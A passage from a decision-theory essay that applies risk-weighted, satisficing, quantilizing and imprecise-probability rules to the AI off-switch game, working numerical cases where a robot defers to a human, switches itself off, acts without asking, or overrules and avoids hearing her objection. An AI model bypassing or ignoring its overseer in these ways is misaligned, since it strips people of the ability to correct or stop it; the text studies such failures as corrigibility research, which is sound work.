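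Investors often use the **mean–variance** rule, which scores an option by its average outcome minus a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from that average. This rule violates dominance. Suppose $U_a$ is either +10 or −1, at even odds, and the penalty is 0.3 times the variance. Deferring yields 10 or 0, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. Switching off scores 0. The robot therefore switches itself off, even though deferring could not have left the human worse off. This happens because the rule penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones.

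The problem is familiar in finance. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares an investment that returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability to one that returns −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but it has a lower ratio of mean to standard deviation.

One repair lets the agent discard part of a good outcome before calculating the score. In the example with +10 and −1, the robot would count only about 3.3 of the 10. Deferring then scores 0.83 and acting −0.17, so the robot defers. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) describes the repaired rule as the closest approximation to mean–variance that never ranks less above more. An example in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*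 (2024) shows that the rule can still rank an option equal to one that dominates it. Those ties arise because the rule ignores gains above some cutoff. They don't affect deference here, because deferring beats switching off by offering some gain and beats acting by avoiding the losses.

Even the unrepaired mean-variance rule never leads a robot to bypass a perfect human. Such a human stops every harmful action, replacing each loss with 0. This raises the mean and can't increase the variance, because it draws the outcomes closer together, so deferring always scores at least as well as acting. However, the rule makes the robot switch itself off too readily. In Russell's example, Rob does so with any penalty above about 0.045 times the variance.

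### Agents that don't look for the best option

Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) puts it, aims at an aspiration level instead of an optimum. If Rob accepts anything with an expected utility of at least 8, he may either book or ask. With a threshold of 15, he would have to ask. Whenever any option meets the threshold, asking does too, because it has the highest expected utility, but a satisficer may instead take the first acceptable option it finds.

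The aspiration level can also apply to the outcome itself. Suppose Rob wants the best chance of an outcome worth at least 50 to Alice. Booking and asking each offer a 10% chance, so Rob has no reason to ask, because his rule doesn't include the possible loss of 40. Some animals behave a little like this. When they expect to find less food than they need, they tend to prefer a variable source to a reliable one.

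Giving up maximisation doesn't remove the general pressure against being switched off, either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give the example of a Pac-Man that can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. For every set of goals that makes dying the best outcome, swapping the value of dying with that of the cherry or the apple gives two that favour survival. Their result also covers agents that satisfice and even ones that choose at random. However, it applies across the whole range of goals an agent might have, not to a robot like Rob that already shares the human's goals.

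Quantilizing is a more cautious proposal from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how often a human would take each one, and picks at random from the top few per cent, ranked by expected utility. Suppose human assistants in Rob's position ask 5% of the time, book 15% of the time and otherwise do nothing. Asking ranks first and booking second, so the top 10% is half asking and half booking, and a Rob that picks from it books without asking half the time. If the assistants asked at least 10% of the time, Rob would always ask.

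According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that relying on such a quantilizer has an expected cost at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution. The quantilizer also takes any particular action at most ten times as often as the base distribution does. If human assistants would disable an off switch once in a million times, Rob would do so at most once in 100,000. This protection comes from how the people behind the base distribution behave, and it would hold even if Rob were certain what Alice wanted.

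## Risk-weighted rules with a fallible human

A robot with a risk-weighted rule will ask a human who never errs, because asking is then at least as good as booking or switching off in every case. This argument fails if Alice can give the wrong answer. She may turn down a hotel she would have loved, which makes asking worse than booking, or approve one she will hate, which makes asking worse than switching off. Rob has to weigh these mistakes against the benefits of asking her, and how much each counts depends on his decision rule.

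### How the rule weighs outcomes

Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, changes one step in the usual calculation. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, reaches it by rearranging the ordinary average. Take a gamble that pays 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4 and 4 dollars with probability 1/4, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. You are certain of at least 1. You have a 1/2 chance of getting at least 1 more, and a 1/4 chance of getting another 2 on top of that. So the gamble is worth

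$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 = 2$$

which is its expected utility. Buchak keeps these steps but first passes each probability through a function $r$. If $r(x) = x^2$, the gamble is worth only $1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 2 = 1.375$.

In general, list the outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of $x_i$. Then

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,\bigl[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\bigr]$$

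where $r$ rises from $r(0) = 0$ to $r(1) = 1$. If $r(x) = x$, this is expected utility again. A convex function such as $x^2$ gives a chance of doing better less weight than its probability, so the bad outcomes count for more and the agent is risk-avoidant. A concave function such as $\sqrt{x}$ does the reverse and would value the same gamble at about 2.71. Maximin is the extreme risk-avoidant case, in which $r$ is 0 for anything short of certainty.

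Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the economist John Quiggin proposed the same formula before Buchak did, in 1982, under the name "anticipated utility". Quiggin was describing how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational.

Expected utility can also represent a cautious person by making each extra dollar worth less than the one before. Buchak argues that this can't explain all caution and cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would always turn down a coin-flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, however rich they were. If that person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down a coin-flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum at all. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if they stood to gain a billion dollars.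 Buchak concludes that some caution concerns the gamble as a whole, and that $r$ represents this attitude separately from the person's beliefs and desires.

If all of Alice's caution lay in her utilities, $U_a$ would already include it, and the 2017 proof for the off-switch game would apply to her robot unchanged. Only caution that enters through $r$ gives the robot a different decision rule.

A special case of REU is already common in finance. *Conditional value at risk* scores an option by the average of its worst cases, say the worst 10%, and ignores everything above them. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) classes it as a rule of Quiggin's type. If α is the fraction of cases that count, the weighting function given in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) is

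$$r(x) = \frac{\max\{x - (1-\alpha),\,0\}}{\alpha}$$

When α is 10%, conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives an improvement no weight unless the chance of doing at least that well exceeds 90%. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes CVaR as a training objective for AI systems that should avoid catastrophic outcomes.

Strictly speaking, conditional value at risk falls outside Buchak's theory. According to Easwaran, Buchak requires $r$ to be strictly increasing, so that improving any possible outcome makes a gamble at least slightly better. Conditional value at risk ignores improvements outside the worst cases, and this matters even with a perfect Alice. In Russell's example, she turns down the hotel 40% of the time, so the worst 10% of cases after asking are all worth 0. Switching off is also worth 0, so a Rob that considers only the worst 10% has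 no reason to prefer asking.

### Refusing free information

A variant of Allais's lottery shows how a risk-avoidant agent can come to refuse free information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a draw from a hundred tickets, with these prizes in dollars:

| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
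| 12 to 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Their agent has $r(x) = x^2$ and values each dollar equally. L1 scores 1,000. L2 gives her a 99% chance of at least 1,000 and a 10% chance of 1,000 more, so it scores

$$0.99^2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.10^2 \times 1{,}000 = 990.1$$

and she chooses L1. In the other pair, L3 scores 12.1 and L4 scores 20, so she chooses L4. These are the preferences that Allais described.

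Suppose that before she chooses between L1 and L2, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets 1,000 dollars either way. If it is, L2 gives her ten chances in eleven of 2,000 dollars, which scores about 1,653, so she will switch to L2. She foresees this, so accepting the information amounts to choosing L2, which scores 990.1 before she is told. Refusing it lets her keep L1, which scores 1,000. She therefore refuses, and would pay up to 9.90 dollars not to be told.

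If she had been told, she would have had a 10% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. An expected-utility maximiser who valued every dollar equally would pick L2 from the start.

Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the problem does not depend on $r(x) = x^2$. Once you know that your ticket is among the first eleven, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4. Anyone with Allais's preferences must then reverse one of them, and when facing that choice would rather not learn whether their ticket is among the first eleven.

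### Wakker's argument

Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) had shown that this happens with every violation of the independence axiom. The argument assumes that the agent can rank all lotteries and ranks them transitively. It needs no formula, and Wakker later said that this was part of the reason for writing it up.

Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, and is offered two mixtures that depend on a chance event, such as a die landing on six. If the event happens, the first mixture gives the agent A and the second gives it B. If it doesn't happen, both give the agent a third lottery, C. The independence axiom requires the agent to prefer the second mixture, because it prefers B to A. An agent that violates the axiom may prefer the first.

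Now suppose that before choosing between the mixtures, the agent can find out, free of charge, whether the event has happened. If it has, the agent will choose B, and if it hasn't, the agent gets C either way. Accepting the information therefore has the same result as choosing the second mixture. The agent prefers the first mixture, so it refuses the information.

In the ticket example, A is a sure 1,000 dollars, B is the ten-in-eleven chance of 2,000, and C is the 1,000 dollars that tickets 12 to 100 pay in any case. Since expected-utility maximisers never refuse free information, Wakker concludes that an agent that never refuses it must satisfy independence.

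The off-switch game has the same structure when Alice's answer is advisory. Suppose Rob would book the hotel if it could not ask. Then C is booking after a yes, which Rob does whether or not it listens. After a no, Rob chooses between booking anyway (A) and switching off (B). If Rob would switch off after a no, but before hearing the answer prefers to book whatever the answer is, it will prefer not to hear it.

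Wakker considers three objections:

- Information may change more than the agent's beliefs. For example, it may be frightening or tiresome to deal with. Wakker replies that such effects belong in the description of the problem, and the argument concerns cases without them.
- The argument might assume that the agent approves in advance of the choices it will make later. That would make it circular, because this assumption is nearly equivalent to independence. Wakker answers that the agent only has to foresee its later choice. It may well wish that it could choose differently.
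- People may welcome information because it leaves them with a simpler problem to think about. Wakker sets this aside by assuming that the agent neither likes nor dislikes the work of analysis.

Wakker admits that these replies can make the argument look circular, since one can explain away any apparent violation of independence by adding to the problem's description. But Wakker still counts the result against rules that violate the axiom, arguing that free information should always be welcome under a good theory of rational choice.

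Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, accepts the argument but notes that in Wakker's set-up the same chance event decides both mixtures. If a separate die decided each one, the agent might be glad to hear the results. Violating independence therefore guarantees a refusal in some possible situation, but not in every situation the agent meets, so whether a particular robot will refuse to ask depends on the numbers.

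Irving LaValle, commenting alongside Sobel, raised a further problem with giving up independence. People who plan ahead usually cut a decision tree short and assign a value to each remaining branch. Without independence this is no longer safe, because a branch's value can depend on what would have happened on the others. LaValle remarked that a reliable plan would then have to cover everything the agent cares about in the future of the universe.

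The result is no longer in dispute. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) cites it as a well-known fact about agents that don't maximise expected utility. The remaining disagreement is about whether refusing information is a fault.

### Misleading evidence

Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that it can be rational to decide without more evidence when the risk that the evidence will mislead you outweighs what you might gain from it. Even true evidence is misleading in this sense if it leads you to an act that turns out worse than the one you would otherwise have chosen. For example, if you hold ticket 1, the news that your ticket is among the first eleven is true, but it leads you to give up a certain 1,000 dollars and you end up with nothing.

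Nearly all relevant evidence carries some risk of this kind. Good's theorem implies that for an expected-utility maximiser, the expected benefit of the evidence always makes up for the risk. A risk-avoidant agent gives the bad cases extra weight, so the benefit may not make up for the risk.

*Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) gives an example in which Mary can go into business with Andy, whom she knows well, or with Bob, who is a safe choice worth 7. Andy is worth 9 if he is honest and −1 if he is a fraud. Mary is 90% sure that he is honest, but investigators are about to report on him, and she loses nothing by waiting for the report. She thinks there is a 12% chance that it will find Andy guilty. If it does, her confidence in him will fall to about 83%.

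With $r(x) = x^2$, choosing Andy now scores 7.1, just above Bob. After a guilty verdict, Andy would score 5.94, so Mary would switch to Bob. Waiting therefore scores 7.05, slightly less than choosing Andy now, so she doesn't wait.

For this to happen, the verdict has to be strong enough to change Mary's mind but too weak to settle whether Andy is guilty. If it couldn't change her mind, she would keep Andy regardless and lose nothing by waiting, and if it were conclusive, it would be well worth waiting for. In a passage quoted in a philosophy handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Buchak explains that caution creates the problem because a risk-avoidant person needs more confidence to take a risk and is therefore "more easily talked out of taking a risk".

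An expected-utility maximiser with Mary's beliefs would read the report and then ignore it, because even after a guilty verdict Andy would have an expected utility of about 7.33 against Bob's 7. The maximiser and the cautious Mary both end up with Andy, but the cautious Mary avoids the report because she would act on it.

Rachael Briggs strengthened the case against Buchak by adding a bribe. Suppose the agent in the ticket example gets 5 dollars for agreeing to learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven. She still expects to switch to L2 if it is, so accepting scores 995.1, and she refuses and ends up with 1,000 dollars. If she had taken the money and kept L1, she would have had 1,005 dollars for certain.

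Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that 1,005 dollars was never among the agent's options. When the agent decides whether to accept the information, she can't also decide what she will do afterwards. Her later self will choose L2, and all she can do now is take that into account. Buchak compares this to two people who each respond sensibly to the other and still reach an outcome they both like less than another. The result is unfortunate, but neither has made a mistake. An agent that could hold itself to a plan would take the 5 dollars and keep L1, and Buchak accepts that as another way out.

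She also grants that her theory has drawbacks, including that a risk-avoidant agent cannot easily break a big decision into parts, because what each part contributes depends on the rest. This is close to LaValle's complaint.

Buchak's reply may show that the agent is not irrational, but it offers little reassurance that a robot would stay under human control. On her account, the agent deciding whether to ask and the agent hearing the answer are like two people with different aims. In the off-switch game, Rob might therefore bypass Alice because it would obey her if she said no.

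Even if designers gave a cautious Rob a separate desire for accurate beliefs, so that it had curiosity as a reason to ask, it would not always ask. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence could be rational as a way of getting what you want and still be a failing in someone who wants to know the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue, against this, that if an agent pursues accuracy with the same caution it brings to everything else, avoiding evidence is sometimes the better way to pursue accuracy too. They leave open whether this counts against Buchak's theory or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence.

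### Binding answers

Neth cites Buchak's and Wakker's results but does not apply their rules to the game. The results below are new calculations from the REU formula.

Consider a binding answer and a robot with a convex $r$. If an expected-utility robot with the same beliefs prefers deferring to acting, then so does this one. Acting and deferring have the same result whenever the human approves. When she rejects, deferring pays a certain 0 and acting pays whatever $U_a$ turns out to be. Since the expected-utility robot prefers to defer, $U_a$ must have a negative average over the cases she rejects. Acting therefore replaces a sure 0 with a gamble that is worse on average. It adds spread without raising the mean, a relation that economists call second-order stochastic dominance. A convex $r$ never favours such a change. (If $r$ has a flat stretch, as in conditional value at risk, the robot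 may rank the two options equal.)

This holds for any pattern of human error, including errors that occur mostly when little is at stake. So a cautious robot will not bypass the human where an expected-utility robot would defer to her.

Caution can make the robot switch itself off, though. Suppose an action is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the human gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Deferring then brings +1 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.5 and −1 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.3, so an expected-utility robot defers. With $r(x) = x^2$, deferring scores

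$$-1 + 0.9^2 \times 1 + 0.4^2 \times 1 = -0.03$$

Acting scores −0.5 and switching off scores 0, so the robot switches itself off. It would have deferred if the human's error rate had been below about 18%. An expected-utility robot would defer to her at any error rate below 50%.

A risk-seeking robot fails in the more dangerous direction. Let an action be worth +10 with probability 0.2 and −0.8 otherwise, and let the human again be wrong 20% of the time. Acting has an expected utility of 1.36 and deferring 1.47, so an expected-utility robot defers. But with $r(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the scores are

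$$\text{acting: } -0.8 + \sqrt{0.2}\times 10.8 = 4.03$$

$$\text{deferring: } -0.8 + \sqrt{0.84}\times 0.8 + \sqrt{0.16}\times 10 = 3.93$$

and the robot acts without asking. By sometimes blocking a good action, the human lowers the chance of the big win from 20% to 16%. That costs an expected-utility robot 0.40, but it costs this one 0.47. She also prevents most of the small losses, which is worth 0.51 to the expected-utility robot and only 0.38 to the risk-seeking one. An advisory answer wouldn't help, because after a no the risk-seeking robot would still score acting at 1.82 and go ahead.

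The same rules give the following results for the two hotels when Alice's answer is binding and she is equally likely to err about good and bad hotels. Each entry gives the error rate at which Rob stops asking her and what Rob does instead.

| Rob's rule | Russell's hotel (−40 to 60) | Neth's hotel (−10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| REU with $r(x) = \sqrt{x}$ | 21%, then books | 0.9%, then books |
| Expected utility | 31%, then books | 1.2%, then books |
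| REU with $r(x) = x^2$ | 26%, then switches off | 2.0%, then books |
| Average of the worst 10% | any error, switches off | any error, switches off |

In Neth's example, where Rob is confident, moderate caution makes it tolerate more mistakes from Alice. With $r(x) = x^2$, the good hotels she would wrongly refuse count for less than they do under expected utility, so Rob keeps asking until her error rate reaches 2.0%. In Russell's example, the cautious Rob stops asking at a lower error rate than the expected-utility Rob does, but it then does nothing, whereas the expected-utility Rob books the hotel when it stops asking.

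The last row shows that an extremely cautious robot can be of little use. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time about Neth's hotel, which is worth 40 to her on average. If Rob asks, there is a 0.2% chance that she approves a hotel she dislikes, at an average loss of 5. The worst tenth of cases then averages −0.1, which is below the 0 from switching off. If Rob considers only that tenth, it will never book the hotel or ask about it unless Alice is infallible, and even then it has no reason to prefer asking to switching off.

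All this assumes that switching off has a guaranteed payoff of 0 in the game. A robot that stops halfway through an operation, or while steering a ship into port, might do more harm than one that carries on. If stopping is riskier than continuing, a cautious robot could have a reason to ignore a human who tells it to stop, and the argument from second-order dominance no longer applies.

### Advisory answers

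When the human's answer is only advisory, a risk-avoidant robot can refuse to hear it. Suppose the human says "approve" with probability 0.9, in which case the action is certain to be worth +3, and "reject" with probability 0.1, in which case the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1.

After a rejection, a robot with $r(x) = x^2$ scores acting at $-1 + 0.5^2 \times 3 = -0.25$, so it would obey and switch off. It can foresee this, which means that listening leads to +3 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The choice it faces at the start is therefore between

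$$\text{listening: } 0.9^2 \times 3 = 2.43$$

$$\text{acting at once: } -1 + 0.95^2 \times 3 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 2.52$$

and it acts without asking. This is the situation that Wakker described. After a rejection, a loss of 1 is an even chance, which is too much for the robot. Before the answer arrives, the same loss has only a 5% chance, and the robot is willing to accept it.

An expected-utility robot would be willing to listen, but it would ignore a rejection because acting would still be worth 0.5 on average. The human's "no" therefore has no effect on either robot. If the answer were binding, neither robot would ask.

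The same thing can happen with Neth's hotel. If Alice's answer is advisory and she errs between 2.0% and 6.9% of the time, a cautious Rob with $r(x) = x^2$ would obey a no, so it books without asking. An expected-utility Rob with the same beliefs would ask her and then overrule her. Above 6.9%, the cautious Rob would overrule her too, so it no longer has a reason to avoid asking. Between 1.2% and 2.0%, the cautious Rob asks Alice and obeys her, while the expected-utility Rob overrules her.

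Neth is right that a risk-avoidant robot, one with a convex $r$, can refuse to ask. In general, though, such a robot acts without asking only when an expected-utility robot with the same beliefs would overrule a rejection. The argument is the same as in the binding case. If $U_a$ had a negative average after a rejection, the risk-avoidant robot would do at least as well by following the human's answer as by acting.

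Information aversion can also lead the robot to switch off. In the example with payoffs of +1 and −1, if the human's answer is only advisory, the cautious robot would act after a yes, because it would then score acting at 0.28, and stop after a no. Listening therefore means following her answer, and the robot scores that at −0.03 before it hears from her. It would rather switch off without hearing her answer, even though it would trust her approval if she gave it.

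In these cases the robot would do what the human said if it heard her. The cautious Rob that books Neth's hotel without asking would cancel the plan if Alice said no before it had booked. So it matters who decides whether Rob asks. If Rob must put every plan to Alice before acting, but her answer is only advisory, a cautious Rob will follow her objection at error rates up to 6.9%, whereas an expected-utility Rob will start to overrule her at 1.2%. If Rob is free to skip the question, the cautious Rob's advantage ends at an error rate of 2.0%.

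## Sets of probabilities and doubt about the human's reliability

Under a risk-weighted rule, Rob still needs an exact figure for how often Alice gives the wrong answer. In Neth's hotel example, the difference between 1% and 2% can matter, and a robot that has just met her can't know which is right. Suppose Rob has seen her answer 14 questions, all correctly. If she erred 20% of the time, the chance of such a run would be about 4%, so Rob might rule out any higher error rate. Every rate from 0 to 20% would remain possible, and Rob can't work out from the record how to spread its confidence over them.

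With imprecise probabilities, Rob can leave the question open by holding a set of probability functions, one for each view that the evidence allows. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, picture the set as a committee whose members agree about utilities but have different probabilities. Under maxmin, an option's score is the lowest expected utility that any member gives it.

When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by conditionalization. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a set $P$ becomes

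$$P(\cdot \mid E) = \{\,p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in P,\ p(E) > 0\,\}$$

after learning $E$. The only members that drop out are those that had given $E$ no chance at all.

Some AI researchers already recommend this approach. Neth cites two works that favour using imprecise probabilities in AI, and a third that proposes an ambiguity-averse decision theory for autonomous security systems. Such a theory counts unknown probabilities against an option. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies sets of probabilities to agents that learn from rewards.

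### Doubt about the human and doubt about the plan

Neth doesn't work through a case with imprecise probabilities, so the calculations below are new. They use an action worth +1 if it is good for the human and −1 if it is bad. Let $g$ be the probability that it is good, and let ε again be the human's error rate. If her answer is binding, the options are worth

$$\text{acting: } 2g - 1 \qquad \text{deferring: } g - \varepsilon \qquad \text{switching off: } 0$$

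First suppose that Rob assigns a single probability, 0.9, to the plan being good, but thinks Alice's error rate could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Acting is worth 0.80 under every probability distribution in his set. Deferring is worth between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on her error rate. Under maxmin, Rob uses the lowest value, 0.70, so he acts without asking. If he instead maximized expected utility and expected Alice to err 5% of the time, he would value deferring at 0.85 and would ask.

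Now suppose Rob knows that Alice errs 10% of the time, but knows only that the plan is good with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. The lowest value of acting is 0 and the lowest value of deferring is 0.40, so Rob defers. If Rob instead maximized expected utility and was sure the probability was 0.95, Rob would act, since acting would be worth 0.90 and deferring 0.85.

| What Rob doesn't know | Act | Defer | Switch off | Maxmin choice |
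|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's error rate (0 to 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | Act |
| Whether the plan is good (0.5 to 0.95) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Defer |
| Both | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Defer |

Maxmin makes Rob behave like an expected-utility robot with the lowest opinion of both the plan and Alice that the evidence allows. A low opinion of the plan is a reason to ask her (or, if it is very low, to switch off), while a low opinion of Alice is a reason not to ask. Maxmin therefore makes Rob cautious about whatever he is unsure of, which may include Alice's reliability, so it does not always favor asking her.

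The two hotels show the same pattern. If Rob puts Alice's error rate at 1%, asking about Neth's hotel has an expected utility of 40.09 and booking it has 40, so Rob asks under expected utility. If Rob knows only that the rate is between 0 and 2%, asking scores 39.68 under maxmin, which is below the 40 for booking, so Rob books. But if Rob knows the rate is 2% and can't decide between Russell's range for the hotel and Neth's, asking scores 17.48 under maxmin and booking scores 10, so Rob asks.

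Rob's choice also depends on which of Alice's errors he is unsure about. In the first example, if Rob knew that she never rejects a good plan but thought she might approve up to a fifth of the bad ones, deferring would score 0.88 and he would ask her. If he were unsure only about how many good plans she might reject, deferring would score 0.72 and he would act without asking. A designer who wants a maxmin robot to defer would therefore do better to give it evidence that Alice rarely blocks good plans than that she catches bad ones.

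If deferring to Alice has at least as high an expected utility as bypassing her under every probability function in Rob's set, then the lowest expected utility of deferring is at least as high as the lowest for bypassing her. So a Rob who uses maxmin will prefer to bypass Alice only if he would also prefer it when maximising expected utility with at least one of those probability functions.

An advisory answer doesn't help in the first example. If Alice says no, the probability that the plan is good could be anything from 0, if she never errs, to about 0.69, if she errs a fifth of the time. The lowest value of acting is then −1, so Rob would stop. If she says yes, the probability is at least 0.97 and Rob would act. Rob would therefore follow her answer either way, which scores 0.70, so it still prefers to act at once for 0.80. Like the risk-avoidant Rob, it avoids asking because it would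 obey a no.

Rob's doubt about Alice may also never go away. Suppose each probability function in his set gives her a fixed error rate that evidence cannot change, and one function's rate is 20%. That function makes a run of a thousand correct answers very unlikely but not impossible, so it stays in the set even if Alice achieves one. Rob's lowest estimate of her reliability therefore remains where it started.

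### Dilation

Learning something can also make a set of probabilities more spread out. Sometimes it does so whatever the agent learns, which is called *dilation*. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and costs you 1 if it is white.

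The chance of black is exactly 1/2, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn is a shortage in the other. The bet is therefore worth 1, and you should take it. But if you first learn which urn the coin selected, your probability for black runs from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold only black marbles or only white ones. The lowest value of the bet is now −1, so under maxmin you turn it down and get 0. You can foresee that this will happen whichever urn it is, so you would pay anything up to 1 not to be told.

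Alice's answer can have this effect on Rob. Let the plan be good with probability 0.7, and let Alice approve half of the plans she sees, but suppose Rob has no idea how her approval is connected to the quality of the plan. The probability that the plan is good *and* she approves it could be any number $x$ from 0.2 to 0.5. After her answer, the probability that the plan is good is

$$\text{after a yes: } \frac{x}{0.5} \qquad\qquad \text{after a no: } \frac{0.7 - x}{0.5}$$

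Both run from 0.4 to 1. At 0.4, acting is worth −0.2, so Rob would switch off after either answer, even after a yes. Listening therefore leads to 0 for certain. Acting at once is worth 0.4, so Rob doesn't ask. (If the answer were binding, deferring would score −0.1, and Rob would act in that case too.)

No member of the committee thinks that a yes and a no are both bad news, because each member's probabilities after the two answers average out at 0.7. The most pessimistic member after a yes believes that Alice approves every bad plan, and the most pessimistic member after a no believes that she catches every bad plan. Maxmin uses the lowest probability after each answer, even though the two come from members that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the upper and lower ends of a range of probabilities leave out part of what the agent believes. Here, they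 leave out that a high probability after one answer goes with a low probability after the other.

Rob would normally have some idea whether Alice's approval is a good sign, so the example may look contrived. Suppose Rob is certain that she does no worse than chance, so $x$ is at least 0.35. Then a yes can only raise the probability that the plan is good and a no can only lower it, so there is no dilation. Rob would follow her answer, and asking scores 0.2, but acting at once still scores 0.4, so Rob doesn't ask. Rob asks only if it is certain that at least 90% of the plans she approves are good.

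So dilation makes the trouble easy to see, but the trouble can arise without it. Bradley and Steele remark that all the cases where it can be permissible to pay to avoid evidence seem to involve dilation. The earlier example with an error rate between 0 and 0.2 seems to be an exception, because a yes in that example always raises the probability that the plan is good and a no always lowers it.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, describes a decision problem much like the one with the urns. Philosophers sometimes call a fee for not learning "negative tuition". In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to the prediction the agent has to make, because this avoids dilation. If Rob followed that advice, it would have no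 reason not to ask Alice, since it could safely ignore her answer. But this would be worse for Alice, because Rob would then carry out the plan whatever she said.

Maxmin is an extreme rule, and one might hope that a milder dislike of unknown probabilities would do less damage. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, use a rule that splits the agent's knowledge into the part with known probabilities and the part about which it knows nothing. The unknown part gets a score somewhere between its best and worst outcomes, depending on the agent's attitude to ambiguity. After either of Alice's answers in the dilation example, the plan has a 0.4 chance of being good, and the remaining 0.6 could go either way. If $v$ is the score of a plan that could go either way, acting now scores

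$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times v$$

For a neutral Rob, $v$ is 0 and acting scores 0.4, the same as before the answer. An ambiguity-averse Rob has a negative $v$. If $v$ is above −2/3, Rob would act after either answer, so listening would not change what it does. But the rule scores listening by how good Rob's options look afterwards, and they look worse than before. Even a very slight aversion to ambiguity would therefore make Rob prefer not to hear the answer.

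People seem to react similarly. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most ambiguity-averse subjects put a negative value on information. If Rob copied Alice's attitude to unknown probabilities, it might well copy this aversion to information too.

### A rule that always permits asking

Each member of the committee has exact probabilities, so by Good's theorem each would want the information, yet they agree to refuse it. Bradley and Steele explain this with two members, Mrs. Black and Mr. White, who are each certain that one of the urns holds all the black marbles but disagree about which. Mrs. Black would want to know which urn the coin selected if she could then place the bet herself. But the committee decides whether to bet, and she knows that under maxmin it will decline once it learns the urn, so she votes against finding out.

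Bradley and Steele's solution is a more permissive rule, the *non-dominated-set rule*, which excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility according to every member. When the members disagree about two options, the committee may choose either, so nobody can predict what it will do after it learns which urn it is. Each member therefore has to give learning a range of values. For Mrs. Black, learning might be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on whether the committee takes the bet in each case. Paying a small fee δ not to learn is worth 1 − δ. Neither is clearly better for her, so the rule permits both.

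They prove that this rule never excludes free evidence. After each possible finding, the committee might choose the act that a given member thinks best. So the range of values she gives to learning includes the value of making all those choices herself. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of not learning, so the value of not learning can't exceed every value in the range.

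The rule still lets an agent pay to avoid evidence, which Bradley and Steele initially called irrational. They settle for requiring only that avoiding evidence never be *obligatory*, and argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. A rule that ranks every pair of options, as maxmin does, must violate the independence axiom, and by Wakker's argument it will then sometimes require the agent to refuse information. The non-dominated-set rule avoids this by giving up completeness.

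In the off-switch game, a rule that merely permits Rob to ask Alice is a weak guarantee of deference. In the first example, where Alice's error rate is between 0 and 0.2, the rule permits Rob to ask or to act at once. If Rob asks and Alice says no, the rule permits Rob to stop or to carry on.

Designers could add a tie-breaking instruction that Rob must switch off whenever the rule permits it, but the rule could then exclude asking. In the dilation example, Rob would switch off after either answer, so under every probability function in the set, asking has an expected value of 0 and acting at once has one of 0.4. Bradley and Steele's proof no longer applies, because Rob will not choose the acts that are best under the more optimistic probability functions.

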